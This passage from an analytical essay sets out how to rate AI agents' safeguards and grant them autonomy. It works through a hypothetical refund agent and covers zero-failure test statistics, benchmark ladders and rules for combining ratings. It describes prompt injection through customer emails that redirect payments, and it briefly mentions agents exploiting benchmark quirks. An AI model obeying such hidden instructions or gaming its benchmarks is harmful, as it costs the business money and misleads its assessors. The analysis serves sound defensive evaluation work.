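Naik and colleagues lower an agent's level when the evidence shows that it fails a requirement. If nobody could check the requirement, they call the result "undetermined" and give a range, from the level the agent would have if it failed the requirement to the level it would have if the assessors ignored it. The headline figure is the lower end, so a release might receive "1 stripe, range 1 to 2", where "stripe" is the model's term for a level.

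Failure and missing evidence call for different responses. If the alarm failed, an engineer has to repair it, whereas if a log is missing, somebody only has to find it or repeat the test. In the trial, the judges left safety requirements undetermined only because they hadn't seen material that was in the release. Recording those requirements as failures would have blamed the developers for a limit of the assessment.

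The retailer uses the lower end of a rating range to set permitted autonomy, because it can't rely on an alarm that nobody has checked. If the agent's monitoring could be level 2 or 3, its profile is (2, 4, 2–3). Under the retailer's threshold table, that permits L2 now, and L3 if the log supports the higher rating. Using the lower end also means that a vendor gains nothing by withholding a log with bad results.

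Some gaps in the evidence do reflect on the product. The revised method separates material that the judges didn't see from material that automated tools searched for in the release and didn't find, and counts only the second as a failure. A retailer could also set a deadline for a missing log, after which it stops treating the log as pending and starts looking for another vendor.

### What a clean result shows

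Suppose the agent gets through 20 injection cases without a failure. Let *p* be the proportion of all such cases in which it would obey the hidden instruction. If the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that obeys one in twenty injected instructions has a 36% chance of passing all 20 cases, so a perfect score does not show that its failure rate is zero.

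What the test does provide is an upper bound. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sheet would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 20 the bound is 13.9%, and *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives the same figure for zero events in twenty components. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/*n*, which gives 15%. *R-BED* (2026) lists the numbers of clean trials needed for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the bounds for two larger sets of prompts.

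| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If the retailer receives ten injection attempts a month, a failure rate of 13.9% would mean about 1.4 wrongful payments a month on average. The true rate may be much lower, but 20 cases are too few to show that. A descriptor that specifies "under 1%" requires 299 test cases with no failures.

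The five repetitions make it tempting to claim 100 clean trials, which would bring the bound down to about 3%. But repeated runs of one case are not independent. If an email fails to fool the agent once, it will probably fail again, and the repeats don't show how the agent would handle a different email. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. With *n* cases, *k* runs of each, and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same case, the effective number of independent trials is

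*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With 20 cases and five runs of each, the effective sample size is 100 if *ρ*, the correlation between runs of the same case, is 0, about 33 if *ρ* is 0.5, and 20 if *ρ* is 1. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count 20. Twenty rewordings of one attack may likewise amount to little more than a single case.

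Repeats are still worth running because they catch attacks that work only some of the time. If an email fools the agent on one run in five, a single run has a 20% chance of exposing it and five runs have a 67% chance.

AI developers' published results often count attempts in ways that don't fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's covered repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic's counted tasks using a 30-attempt measure, and one on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. These figures can't simply be treated as counts of independent trials. A reported "0%" may also not mean zero failures, since two failures in 500 (0.4%) would round to 0%. A level descriptor should therefore require both the number of failures and the number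 of trials.

The bound also depends on where the cases came from, because the formula in *R-BED* assumes trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. But attackers look for an email that works and send it again, rather than picking emails at random. A clean test puts an upper bound on the failure rate for attacks like those in the suite, provided the agent behaves the same way outside the test, but it provides little evidence about a new kind of attack.

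Ratings should cover the protection mechanism as well as the test result. If a payment system can send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, no wording in an email can redirect the money. Twenty test cases can then check that the restriction is in place, since such restrictions tend to work every time or not at all. If the only protection is the model's own judgement, each new wording could make it fail, and 20 cases are far too few to support a level 4 rating.

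A test that allows no failures can also reject agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail a test of 299 cases about one time in four. A larger test that allows some failures makes this less likely. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers control policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates the sizes needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Testers have to choose one of these sizes before they start. If they begin with 45 runs and add more whenever the agent fails, they give a bad agent several chances to pass, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

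### Levels that are benchmark results

McGregor and colleagues' ladder comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI. Each level above the first corresponds to passing benchmarks for a named task, so an agent could be at a high level for ordering shop stock and at the lowest level for selling cars.

| Level | What the agent has to show for the task |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task |
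| R1, capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private data, involves the user and handles unusual situations |
| R4, secure | It resists attackers and refuses to help them |
| R5, reliable | It meets the remaining requirements, such as predictability and accurate explanations |

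The order is fixed, except that testers may assess the three parts of R3 in parallel. The main reason for the order is to save money, because benchmarks are expensive and there are thousands of possible tasks. McGregor and colleagues would build the R2 benchmark for a task only once some product has reached R1, because nobody will buy an agent that stays within its bounds but can't do the job. Security comes late because an agent that leaks data or does things outside its task is unlikely to withstand an attacker.

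Some of the descriptors are easy to turn into tests. For R2, a tester asks an airline's booking agent for concert tickets and checks that it declines. Others are harder to test. One example of a statement that the finished benchmarks might support is that customers make bookings successfully 99.9% of the time. By the calculation above, showing this would take 2,995 independent bookings without a failure. Another example is that an agent is "resistant to all known attack tactics", which no fixed set of cases could establish for long.

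The first step of the ladder relies on existing research benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues consider poor results on an airline benchmark good evidence that an agent can't handle airline bookings, but good results weaker evidence that it can, because an agent may exploit some quirk of the benchmark. R1 is supposed to confirm the result with a stricter test.

In December 2025, no product had got that far. McGregor and colleagues looked at four tasks. For airline booking, retail orders and mobile phone support, they reported how often agents passed four runs in a row. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs does this only 66% of the time. None of the three tasks had results good enough to justify building an R1 benchmark. The fourth task was running a simulated vending machine business, scored as a percentage of an arbitrary $10,000 profit target. McGregor and colleagues thought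 performance on this task "may" warrant an R1 benchmark but wanted a closer look. They gave no numerical threshold for moving from R0 to R1, so that decision is a matter of judgement.

The higher levels had descriptions but almost no tests. McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark above research grade that met their standards of integrity. Their appendix reports no existing benchmark for at least nine of the fifteen principles behind the levels. Behaviours without a benchmark include asking for consent before charging a card, recovering from a system outage, and noticing that a request for "Portland" could mean Oregon or Maine. Many security tests measured whether a model could be talked into breaking its rules, but none covered every form of attack.

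Agents have improved greatly since then, so the four task results probably understate what current products can do. But this improvement doesn't replace the missing benchmarks, and as of October 2026 Naik and colleagues still describe the ladder as a prototype.

The fixed order is also awkward for setting permitted autonomy. The refund agent reads email from strangers, so the retailer needs to know from the start how well it resists attacks. An agent at R3 might be excellent at everything except security, and the retailer couldn't tell from its level whether it had narrowly failed the R4 test or never taken it. The retailer could keep the tests but drop the order, and record each result as a separate dimension in the profile.

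### A descriptor with a number in it

A number can make a descriptor look testable when important parts of the test are missing. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a model called AAM/5C for companies whose computer systems run partly on AI agents. Goujon works at IBM, and the book is a preprint without peer review. It has five autonomy levels, each with a criterion for reaching it:

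- Level 0: the system triggers no action.
- Level 1: scripts carry out recurring tasks when a person starts them.
- Level 2: the system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and logs each recommendation, and a person decides.
- Level 3: the system carries out actions of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision, and passes anything outside its domain to people, with enough staff to handle those cases.
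- Level 4: the system also carries out highly important actions within a bounded domain. A separate policy engine has to authorise every action, and every action has to be reversible in under five minutes.

The five-minute limit applies to anything the system does autonomously, at any level. Goujon measures it from detection of the problem to the return to the earlier state. Before acting, the system must have either a saved copy of that state or a tested way to compensate for the action. If an action can't meet the limit, a person has to handle it, however trivial it is. For the retailer, this rules out autonomous bank transfers, which "actions should be reversible where possible" would not.

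The most serious omission is the time before detection. Suppose the refund agent starts issuing 30 wrong vouchers an hour at one in the morning, and nobody notices until eight, when there are 210. If staff can cancel any one voucher in four minutes, each cancellation is within the limit, even though customers have had some of the vouchers for seven hours. The limit covers the speed of each repair, while the size of the damage falls under the monitoring dimension.

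It also doesn't specify how many actions staff have to reverse at once. At four minutes each, one person would need 14 hours to cancel all 210 vouchers. It doesn't define what counts as a return to the earlier state when a customer has already spent the voucher, and compensation may repay the retailer without restoring that state.

Finally, Goujon labels the five minutes a design target and reports no measurements anywhere in the book. Anyone adopting it would still have to decide how many rehearsals to run and who should run them. Goujon does recognise this problem elsewhere. Before any agent may act, the model requires thirty days in which the records show no agent action outside the authorised route. He notes that a count of zero means little unless the records cover everything, and that a pilot with few actions needs a longer period. If only 20 test actions went through the system in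 those thirty days and none left the authorised route, the upper bound on the violation rate would again be about 14%, even if the actions are treated as independent.

A fuller descriptor for the retailer's "ability to undo actions" might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> In 29 rehearsals, a third of them at night, an outside tester issues a wrong refund without warning the staff. Each time, the retailer recovers the full amount and corrects the order record within two hours of the refund. In one more rehearsal, the tester issues 200 wrong refunds at once, and the retailer recovers them all within a day. The result lapses when the payment provider, the agent version or the night staffing changes.

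Because the clock starts at the refund, a slow alarm now counts against this dimension as well as against monitoring. A retailer that wants to keep the two dimensions distinct can record the time to detection and the time to recovery separately, and set a limit on their sum.

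## Combining the dimension levels into one result

Suppose another vendor offers the retailer a refund agent, and the assessors rate it from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

| Containment | Oversight | Resistance to injected instructions | Traceability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The agent runs in a well-isolated environment, it logs every decision, and the retailer can recover most wrong refunds. But its only protection against hidden instructions is a set of markers around each customer's email, and the model can ignore those markers. The agent's profile is (4, 3, 1, 4, 3), and the retailer has to turn those five numbers into one permitted level of autonomy.

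*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, describes readiness levels that make a convenient scale of permissions. At level 1, an agent finds and summarises approved information. At level 2, it prepares actions and a person approves each one. At level 3, it carries out limited actions on its own within set boundaries, and at level 4, it runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. These permissions are labelled P1 to P4 here to distinguish them from the user roles L1 to L5.

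### The same agent under four rules

An averaging rule gives each dimension a weight *w*ᵢ and computes

*M*(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

With equal weights, the refund agent scores 15/5 = 3. If the retailer treats a mean of 3 as P3, the agent may issue small refunds without anyone's approval, even though a stranger can direct its payments by email. Giving injection resistance a heavier weight lowers the mean only slowly. If that dimension has weight *w* and the other four have weight 1, the mean is (14 + *w*)/(4 + *w*), which stays at 2 or above until *w* exceeds 6.

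A gate can correct the mean without changing the weights. The retailer might allow nothing above P2 until injection resistance reaches level 2:

result = min(*M*(*p*), *g*), where *g* = 2 while the requirement is unmet and 4 afterwards

This gives min(3, 2) = 2, so a clerk has to approve each refund.

The floor rule takes the lowest level:

*F*(*p*) = min(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

Here the lowest level is 1, and the agent may only look up orders and summarise complaints.

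A threshold table sets a minimum *t* for each permission *a* on each dimension *i*. The result is the highest permission whose minimums the agent meets in full:

*T*(*p*) = the largest *a* such that *m*ᵢ ≥ *t*ₐ,ᵢ for every dimension *i*

The retailer's table might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Permission | Containment | Oversight | Injection resistance | Traceability | Reversibility |
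|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, find and summarise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P2, act with approval | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| P3, limited actions alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P4, whole workflows | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The agent meets every minimum for P2 but falls short of P3 on injection resistance, so it gets P2. The retailer accepts level 1 on injection for P2 because a clerk will see each refund before the money is paid out. The P2 row therefore has a high minimum for oversight, because a clerk who approves everything without reading it would leave the agent with almost no protection.

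A threshold table can also be stricter than the floor rule. An agent at level 2 on all five dimensions gets P2 under the floor rule but only P1 from this table, because the table requires stronger oversight for P2.

### Why the average depends on the labels

Whether one weak dimension should limit the agent's overall autonomy depends on how the safeguards work together. Averaging the levels has a separate problem that comes from the numbers themselves.

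Suppose agent A is rated (1, 4) on two dimensions and agent B is rated (2, 2), so A averages 2.5 and B averages 2. If the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 are renumbered 1, 5, 6, 7 on both dimensions, A averages 4 and B averages 5, even though the order of the levels and the test results haven't changed.

| Labels for the four steps | Agent A | Agent B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (1, 4), mean 2.5 | (2, 2), mean 2 | A |
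| 1, 5, 6, 7 | (1, 7), mean 4 | (5, 5), mean 5 | B |

An ordinal scale records only the order of its levels, so both sets of labels describe the ratings equally well. The average ranks A first under one set and B first under the other, so the ranking depends on which labels are used.

Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 implies that the gaps between them are equal, which is quite implausible for injection resistance. Going from level 1 to level 2 might mean that a clerk now approves every refund after the agent has read an email, while going from level 3 to level 4 might mean only a somewhat larger test. The labels 1, 5, 6, 7 could well be closer to the real spacing, but the assessors never measured the gaps, so they can't justify either set.

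Some comparisons do stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order and uses the same labels for every dimension. If two profiles are each sorted from lowest level to highest, and one is at least as high as the other in every position, its unweighted average will also be at least as high. A and B fail this test because A is lower in the first position and higher in the second.

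Cut-offs have the same weakness. The refund agent averages 3 with the usual labels. With the labels 1, 5, 6, 7 it averages 5.4, which falls between the new labels for levels 2 and 3. A retailer that requires an average of level 3 for P3 would therefore grant P3 with the usual labels and refuse it with the new ones.

Averaging is valid when the numbers measure a quantity. If the retailer could estimate how much money each weakness would cost it in a month, it could add up the losses, provided it allowed for weaknesses that make each other worse. It would then be comparing amounts of money and would no longer need the levels.

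The median avoids the labelling problem, since the middle rating stays in the middle under any shared relabelling. It isn't much use for setting permissions, though, because it may not reflect the weakness that matters most. The refund agent's sorted levels are 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, so its median is 3, and it would still be 3 if traceability and containment both dropped a level.

### What the floor rule assumes

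The floor rule also works after any relabelling that applies to all dimensions at once, because the lowest level stays lowest. It can fail when only one dimension is relabelled.

Suppose agent C has level 2 on injection resistance and level 4 on reversibility, while agent D has level 3 on both. The floor rule gives C a 2 and D a 3. The security team then decides its injection scale is too coarse and inserts two new levels between the old levels 1 and 2, so the old levels 2, 3 and 4 become 4, 5 and 6. The payments team leaves the reversibility scale unchanged.

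| Injection scale | Agent C | Agent D | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 4), minimum 2 | (3, 3), minimum 3 | D |
| With two steps inserted | (4, 4), minimum 4 | (5, 3), minimum 3 | C |

The agents' safety has not changed, but C now ranks above D. The floor rule compares an injection level directly with a reversibility level, so it works only if level 2 on one means about as much safety as level 2 on the other.

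Writing the rule as a threshold table makes this assumption visible. Let every minimum in row *a* equal *a*:

*t*ₐ,ᵢ = *a* for every dimension *i*

Under the floor rule, an agent qualifies for permission *a* exactly when all its levels are at least *a*. Its highest permission is therefore its lowest level, min(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ). The rule is equivalent to a complete threshold table with 1s in the first row, 2s in the second and so on, so anyone who adopts it should be able to defend every cell.

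Defining the levels of every dimension in the same terms is one way to make the cells defensible. Sure rates twelve dimensions on the same scale: 0 for uncontrolled, 1 for manual, 2 for defined in a document, 3 for enforced while the agent runs, and 4 for enforced, monitored and replayable from records. Levels can then be compared across dimensions by how firmly the company applies a control, but not by how much harm the control prevents. A retailer that enforces, monitors and logs a £5,000 refund limit could reach level 4 and still lose more than a competitor whose staff check a £50 limit by hand.

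A threshold table with its own minimum in each cell doesn't need levels to be comparable across dimensions, because it uses only their order within each dimension. If the security team renumbers its scale, the retailer renumbers the injection column to match, and every agent keeps its permission.

Looking up the highest permission that each dimension's level would support on its own shows which dimension limits an agent. The refund agent's levels become (P4, P3, P2, P4, P3), so the third dimension limits it to P2. Any threshold table whose minimums never fall from one row to the next gives the same result as translating each level into a permission and taking the lowest. The floor rule skips the translation, which is safe only if the same level number supports the same permission on every dimension.

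The table takes work to fill in. Five dimensions and four permissions make twenty cells, and all but the five in the P1 row, which is trivial here, need a reason. A single row also can't represent a trade-off. The retailer may be willing to grant P3 with injection resistance at only 2 if reversibility is 4, for example because every refund is a voucher that it can cancel. It can then add a second P3 row with those minimums and let an agent qualify through either row.

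With enough alternative rows, a designer can write any rule that never lowers an agent's permissions when its ratings improve. Each row is a specific trade-off that someone can challenge. But an averaging rule sets the result for all 1,024 possible profiles on five four-step scales at once, including trade-offs that nobody has considered.

### Averages in published frameworks

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted mean to assess one proposed action at a time. A language model gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1 on each dimension *d* in each relevant context *c*, and the framework combines the scores as follows:

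*γ* = 100 × Σ*d* *u*d (Σ*c* *p*c|d *s*c,d) / Σ*d* *u*d

Here *s* is the risk score, *u* is the weight of the dimension, and *p* is the weight of the context within that dimension. Under the sample cut-offs, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically. One between 30 and 60 needs safeguards that depend on how the risk is distributed, and one above 60 goes to a person.

If the refund agent's levels are converted to risk in equal steps, from 0 for level 4 to 1 for level 1, its five scores are 0, 0.33, 1, 0 and 0.33. With equal weights, *γ* is 33, just inside the middle band. If the retailer then rates a sixth dimension and the agent reaches level 4 on it, *γ* falls to 28 and the refund goes ahead automatically, even though the agent is just as likely as before to obey a hidden instruction.

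Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. Their concentration measure, which runs from 0 to 100, is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores. The refund agent gets 73 with five dimensions and 71 with six. For an action with low average risk and high variance, they recommend a targeted review of the outliers, which is the right response here. However, their example cut-off for automatic approval uses only the average. A retailer that adopted this method would need to add the concentration measure to the rule, for instance by blocking automatic approval when the measure exceeds some value.

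Multiplying ordinal levels creates a further problem, because the result can depend on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for agents in financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The impact *I* runs from 1 to 10 and the autonomy *A* from 1 to 5. *T* is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights range from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 2 has an *I* × *A* product of 20, so it ranks above one with impact 3 and autonomy 5, whose product is 15. If the autonomy scale ran from 0 to 4, the products would be 10 and 12, and the second agent would rank higher.

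The cap on *T* fixes a flaw in simpler scores, which can overrate an agent that has many read-only tools. One agent in the example inventory only indexes documents but has 60 such tools. Adding the tool weights to impact times autonomy would give it a score of 32, higher than the 29 for an agent that values collateral. With the cap and the blend, it gets 9.2, well below the 15.2 it would need to leave the lowest-risk tier.

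The tool term can raise the tier of an agent that already has some points, although they describe their proof as showing that tool breadth alone never raises an agent's tier. They prove that the tool term contributes at most 8 points, which can't lift an agent out of the lowest-risk tier by itself. But an agent with impact 5, autonomy 3 and no tools scores 9.0, which puts it in the lowest-risk tier. With 40 read-only tools, it scores 17.0, which puts it in the middle tier.

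Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj use a simple rule instead of a score for their most consequential decision, which is what an institution should block when an agent fails its tests. Other agents that use the failed agent's output may be working with bad data, so the rule blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. They had considered adding 15 points to an agent's score for each failed agent it depends on and 5 for each blocked one, then blocking any agent whose added points reached 15. They rejected this because three blocked agents would count the same as one failed agent, purely because of how someone chose the penalties. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked exactly the six agents downstream of it. They still use the points, but only to report how severe the disruption is.

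### Letting a minimum or a gate override the score

The ML Test Score, which Breck and colleagues published in 2017 to assess whether a machine-learning system was ready for production, is a precedent for using the lowest score as the overall result. As Naik and colleagues describe it, the rubric has 28 tests in four sections. A test earns half a point if the team runs it by hand and a full point if it is automated. The overall score is the lowest section score, so that teams don't neglect any section, and a team with section scores of 7, 6, 6 and 1 gets 1.

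This lets test results offset one another within a section but not between sections, so putting a weak property in the same section as a strong one can again hide the weakness.

Sure sets a fixed minimum only for "high-risk" dimensions, on which an agent should reach level 3 or 4 before it goes into production. The standard also depends on the use, so an agent that summarises public answers to common questions needs less evidence than one that can start refunds. If the retailer counted injection resistance as high-risk, its agent would have to stay out of production, even if a clerk approved every payment.

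In one of Sure's invented cases, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a supplier, while company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. Without the framework's controls, the agent is rated level 1 on tool safety, audit, conflict handling and failure behaviour, level 2 on authority and policy enforcement, and level 3 on business fitness. With the controls, business fitness stays at level 3 because the workflow was already useful, and the other six dimensions rise to level 4.

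Business fitness is a good reason not to apply a floor rule to all twelve dimensions. An agent with excellent safeguards and little commercial value is a poor investment, but its low value doesn't make it dangerous. Treating only the high-risk dimensions as essential solves this problem, but two teams may choose different dimensions.

Naik and colleagues combine an average and a minimum in AgentStripes. Each capability *i* has a rating *r*ᵢ from 0 to 3 and an evidence credit *e*ᵢ, which is 0.5 for documentation, 0.7 for most code, 0.85 for the developer's own runs, 0.95 for a published test suite and 1 for tests by the assessor or an independent party. Weights *w*ᵢ of 3, 2 or 1 reflect how much harm a weakness could do. The score is

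*S* = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ/3) *e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Each 12.5 points of *S* earns one stripe, up to seven. Three gates then limit the result:

final stripes = min(score stripes, basics limit, safety limit, demonstration limit)

| Gate | Condition | Most stripes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | Documented purpose, ability to run, clear tools or protected secrets rated below 1 | 0 |
| Safety | Any applicable safety capability, such as separating outside content from instructions, rated below 2 | 1 |
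| Demonstration | Weakest evidence for a safety behaviour is documentation or code | 2 |
| Demonstration | Weakest evidence is the developer's own runs | 4 |
| Demonstration | Weakest evidence is a published suite or the assessor's sandbox | 6 |

The worked example is an invented agent with ten capabilities. Seven established ones give 6.8 weighted points out of 14, a score of 48.57, which earns three stripes. The eighth is an "emerging" practice, which counts only if it raises the score. Including it brings the total to 8.2 out of 16, a score of 51.25, which earns four stripes. The ninth is also emerging but would lower the score, so it isn't counted. The assessors couldn't check the tenth, and if they count it as zero, the score drops to 48.24, which earns three stripes.

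The choice between three and four does not affect the result, because the demonstration gate limits the example agent to two stripes. The agent passes the basics and safety gates, but the only evidence for its safety behaviours is code.

The score has the weaknesses of an average. It treats a rating of 3 as three times a rating of 1, and evidence from documentation as worth five sevenths of evidence from code. As a result, a strong mechanism that the assessors know only from a manual contributes 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 from an adequate one they have seen in code. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated these numbers. The gates depend only on the order of the ratings and evidence grades, and in their trial the gates determined almost every level.

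Only the score separates two levels that have the same gates. Stripes 3 and 4 both require evidence from the developer's own runs, so a buyer should put less weight on the difference between them than on the difference between Stripes 2 and 3.

### When the highest risk decides

Many frameworks rate danger rather than safeguards, so a higher number is worse and the highest number decides. On a four-step scale, an agent's risk on each dimension could be *r*ᵢ = 5 − *m*ᵢ. Then

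max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) = 5 − min(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

The refund agent's levels convert to risks of (1, 2, 4, 1, 2). Its highest risk, 4, gives the same information as its lowest safeguard level, 1, so taking the highest risk also assumes that the steps between levels are comparable across dimensions.

For about twenty years, US government agencies have classified their computer systems by the highest of several ratings. Under Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (2004), an agency separately rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Under Standard 200 (2006), the highest of the three ratings, called the "high-water mark", becomes the impact level of the whole system, and the agency uses that level to choose the system's minimum security controls. For example, a refund database rated moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and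 low for availability is a high-impact system.

In the rule *a* = *f*(*p*, *u*), the high-water mark applies to the use, *u*, and determines how strong the safeguards need to be. The floor rule applies to the profile, *p*, and summarises how strong they are. A retailer could use both by rating the danger of bank refunds, choosing a threshold table strict enough for that danger, and then checking the agent's profile against the table.

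In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve risk dimensions and appear to combine the highest score with the average. An agent is in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has full autonomy (L5 on the scale of user roles). It is in the medium tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in the low tier if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. They explain that they keep the average because it helps to separate medium from low.

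In fact the average never changes the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and that score already rules out the low tier. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1. The scoring rule is therefore just

tier = max(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₂)

with separate adjustments for autonomy. The average can still describe how widespread the risks are, which Liu and colleagues also use it for, but a designer who copied the rule could leave it out of the calculation.

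In the framework's illustrative scores, a single rating can decide the tier. A typical decision-support system averages only 1.42 but goes into the high tier because it handles regulated data and scores 3 on data sensitivity. A typical transaction agent averages 1.25 and goes into the medium tier. Its score for action authority is 1, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", but the accompanying text describes agents that execute payments. The rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. Correcting this score to 3 would raise the agent's average only to 1.42 but move it to the high tier.

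Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use the same rule to decide who should have access to an AI system. They assign a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four axes and take the highest:

*T* = max(*T*capability, *T*autonomy, *T*domain, *T*usage and safety)

The lowest tier is for education and allows open access, while the highest allows access only to vetted organisations. Autonomy can override capability, so a system that acts for long periods with delegated authority, or that can acquire resources and modify its own deployment, should move towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. "Towards" is vaguer than the formula, which needs a definite tier on each axis. A developer can't get a lower tier by declaring an innocent purpose, since a system offered for education is still placed in the tier that matches its capability.

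This framework can use autonomy as an input because its output is a class of permitted users. The same override would be circular in a framework that sets permitted autonomy, because the retailer would need to know how independently the agent will act before deciding how much autonomy to allow.

### From one overall score to separate triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, has moved away from giving each model a single overall score. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The highest rating became the overall score. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

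According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company later reduced the levels to two thresholds, High and Critical, each with its own commitments. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. High means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open a new one. A model that reaches High needs different safeguards depending on the category:

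| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse, for external release | Safeguards against misalignment, for large internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required | — |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required | Required |
| AI self-improvement | Required | — | — |

The framework no longer needs an overall score. For each type of safeguard, OpenAI has to meet the strictest requirement that any category triggers. If *q*c,j is the standard that category *c* demands of safeguard *j*, then

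required standard for safeguard *j* = the maximum of *q*c,j over all categories *c*

This sets a separate high-water mark for each safeguard instead of one for the whole model. It avoids imposing misuse controls on a model whose only High rating is for self-improvement. The retailer could do the same, lowering the refund limit if reversibility is poor and requiring a clerk's approval if injection resistance is poor.

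One category is still enough to change what OpenAI has to do. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards whatever the model's results in biology. The 2025 text had no standard ready for this case, a gap that an outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already identified. The text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the policy again by August 2026.

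Rules based on the highest risk also depend on which categories are included. Removing a category can lower the result but never raise it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies, so a model's persuasiveness no longer affects its result under the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi found the company's reasons unconvincing and argued that societal responses to persuasion don't relieve OpenAI of responsibility for it.

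These triggers determine which safeguards a model needs, but someone still has to judge whether they are sufficient together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Reviewers can consider whether one layer makes up for weaknesses in another, which a floor rule on separate ratings doesn't allow for. But without minimums fixed in advance, two panels could grant different permissions for the same profile.

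## When the weakest dimension should decide

Whether a strong dimension can make up for a weak one depends on how failures lead to harm. Suppose the retailer's refund agent could lose money in four ways. It might obey an instruction hidden in an email, act on a false note in its memory, make a payment for a clerk who had no authority to request it, or overpay a customer to close a complaint. Any one of these failures is enough to cause a loss, so however well the retailer protects the agent's memory, a hidden instruction can still lead the agent to send money to a stranger.

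Reliability engineers call this a series system, because it works only if every part works. If part *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here are some invented chances of a wrongful payment in a given month.

| Change | Hidden instructions | Each of the other three | At least one failure |
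|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 22.4% |
| Cut the three small chances tenfold | 20% | 0.1% | 20.2% |
| Cut the large chance to 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.9% |

A tenfold improvement on three dimensions barely changes the total. Even if the vendor made all three perfect, the retailer would still face a 20% chance of a wrongful payment.

A more general result holds whether or not the failures are independent:

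max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ *P* ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ

The left-hand side is the best argument for the floor rule. When any one failure is enough to cause harm, the system can't be safer than its weakest dimension. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar point, that the functioning of a complex engineered system "can be bounded by its weakest component". The retailer will rarely know the probabilities, but it only needs to assume that a low level goes with a high chance of failure.

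### What each rule rewards

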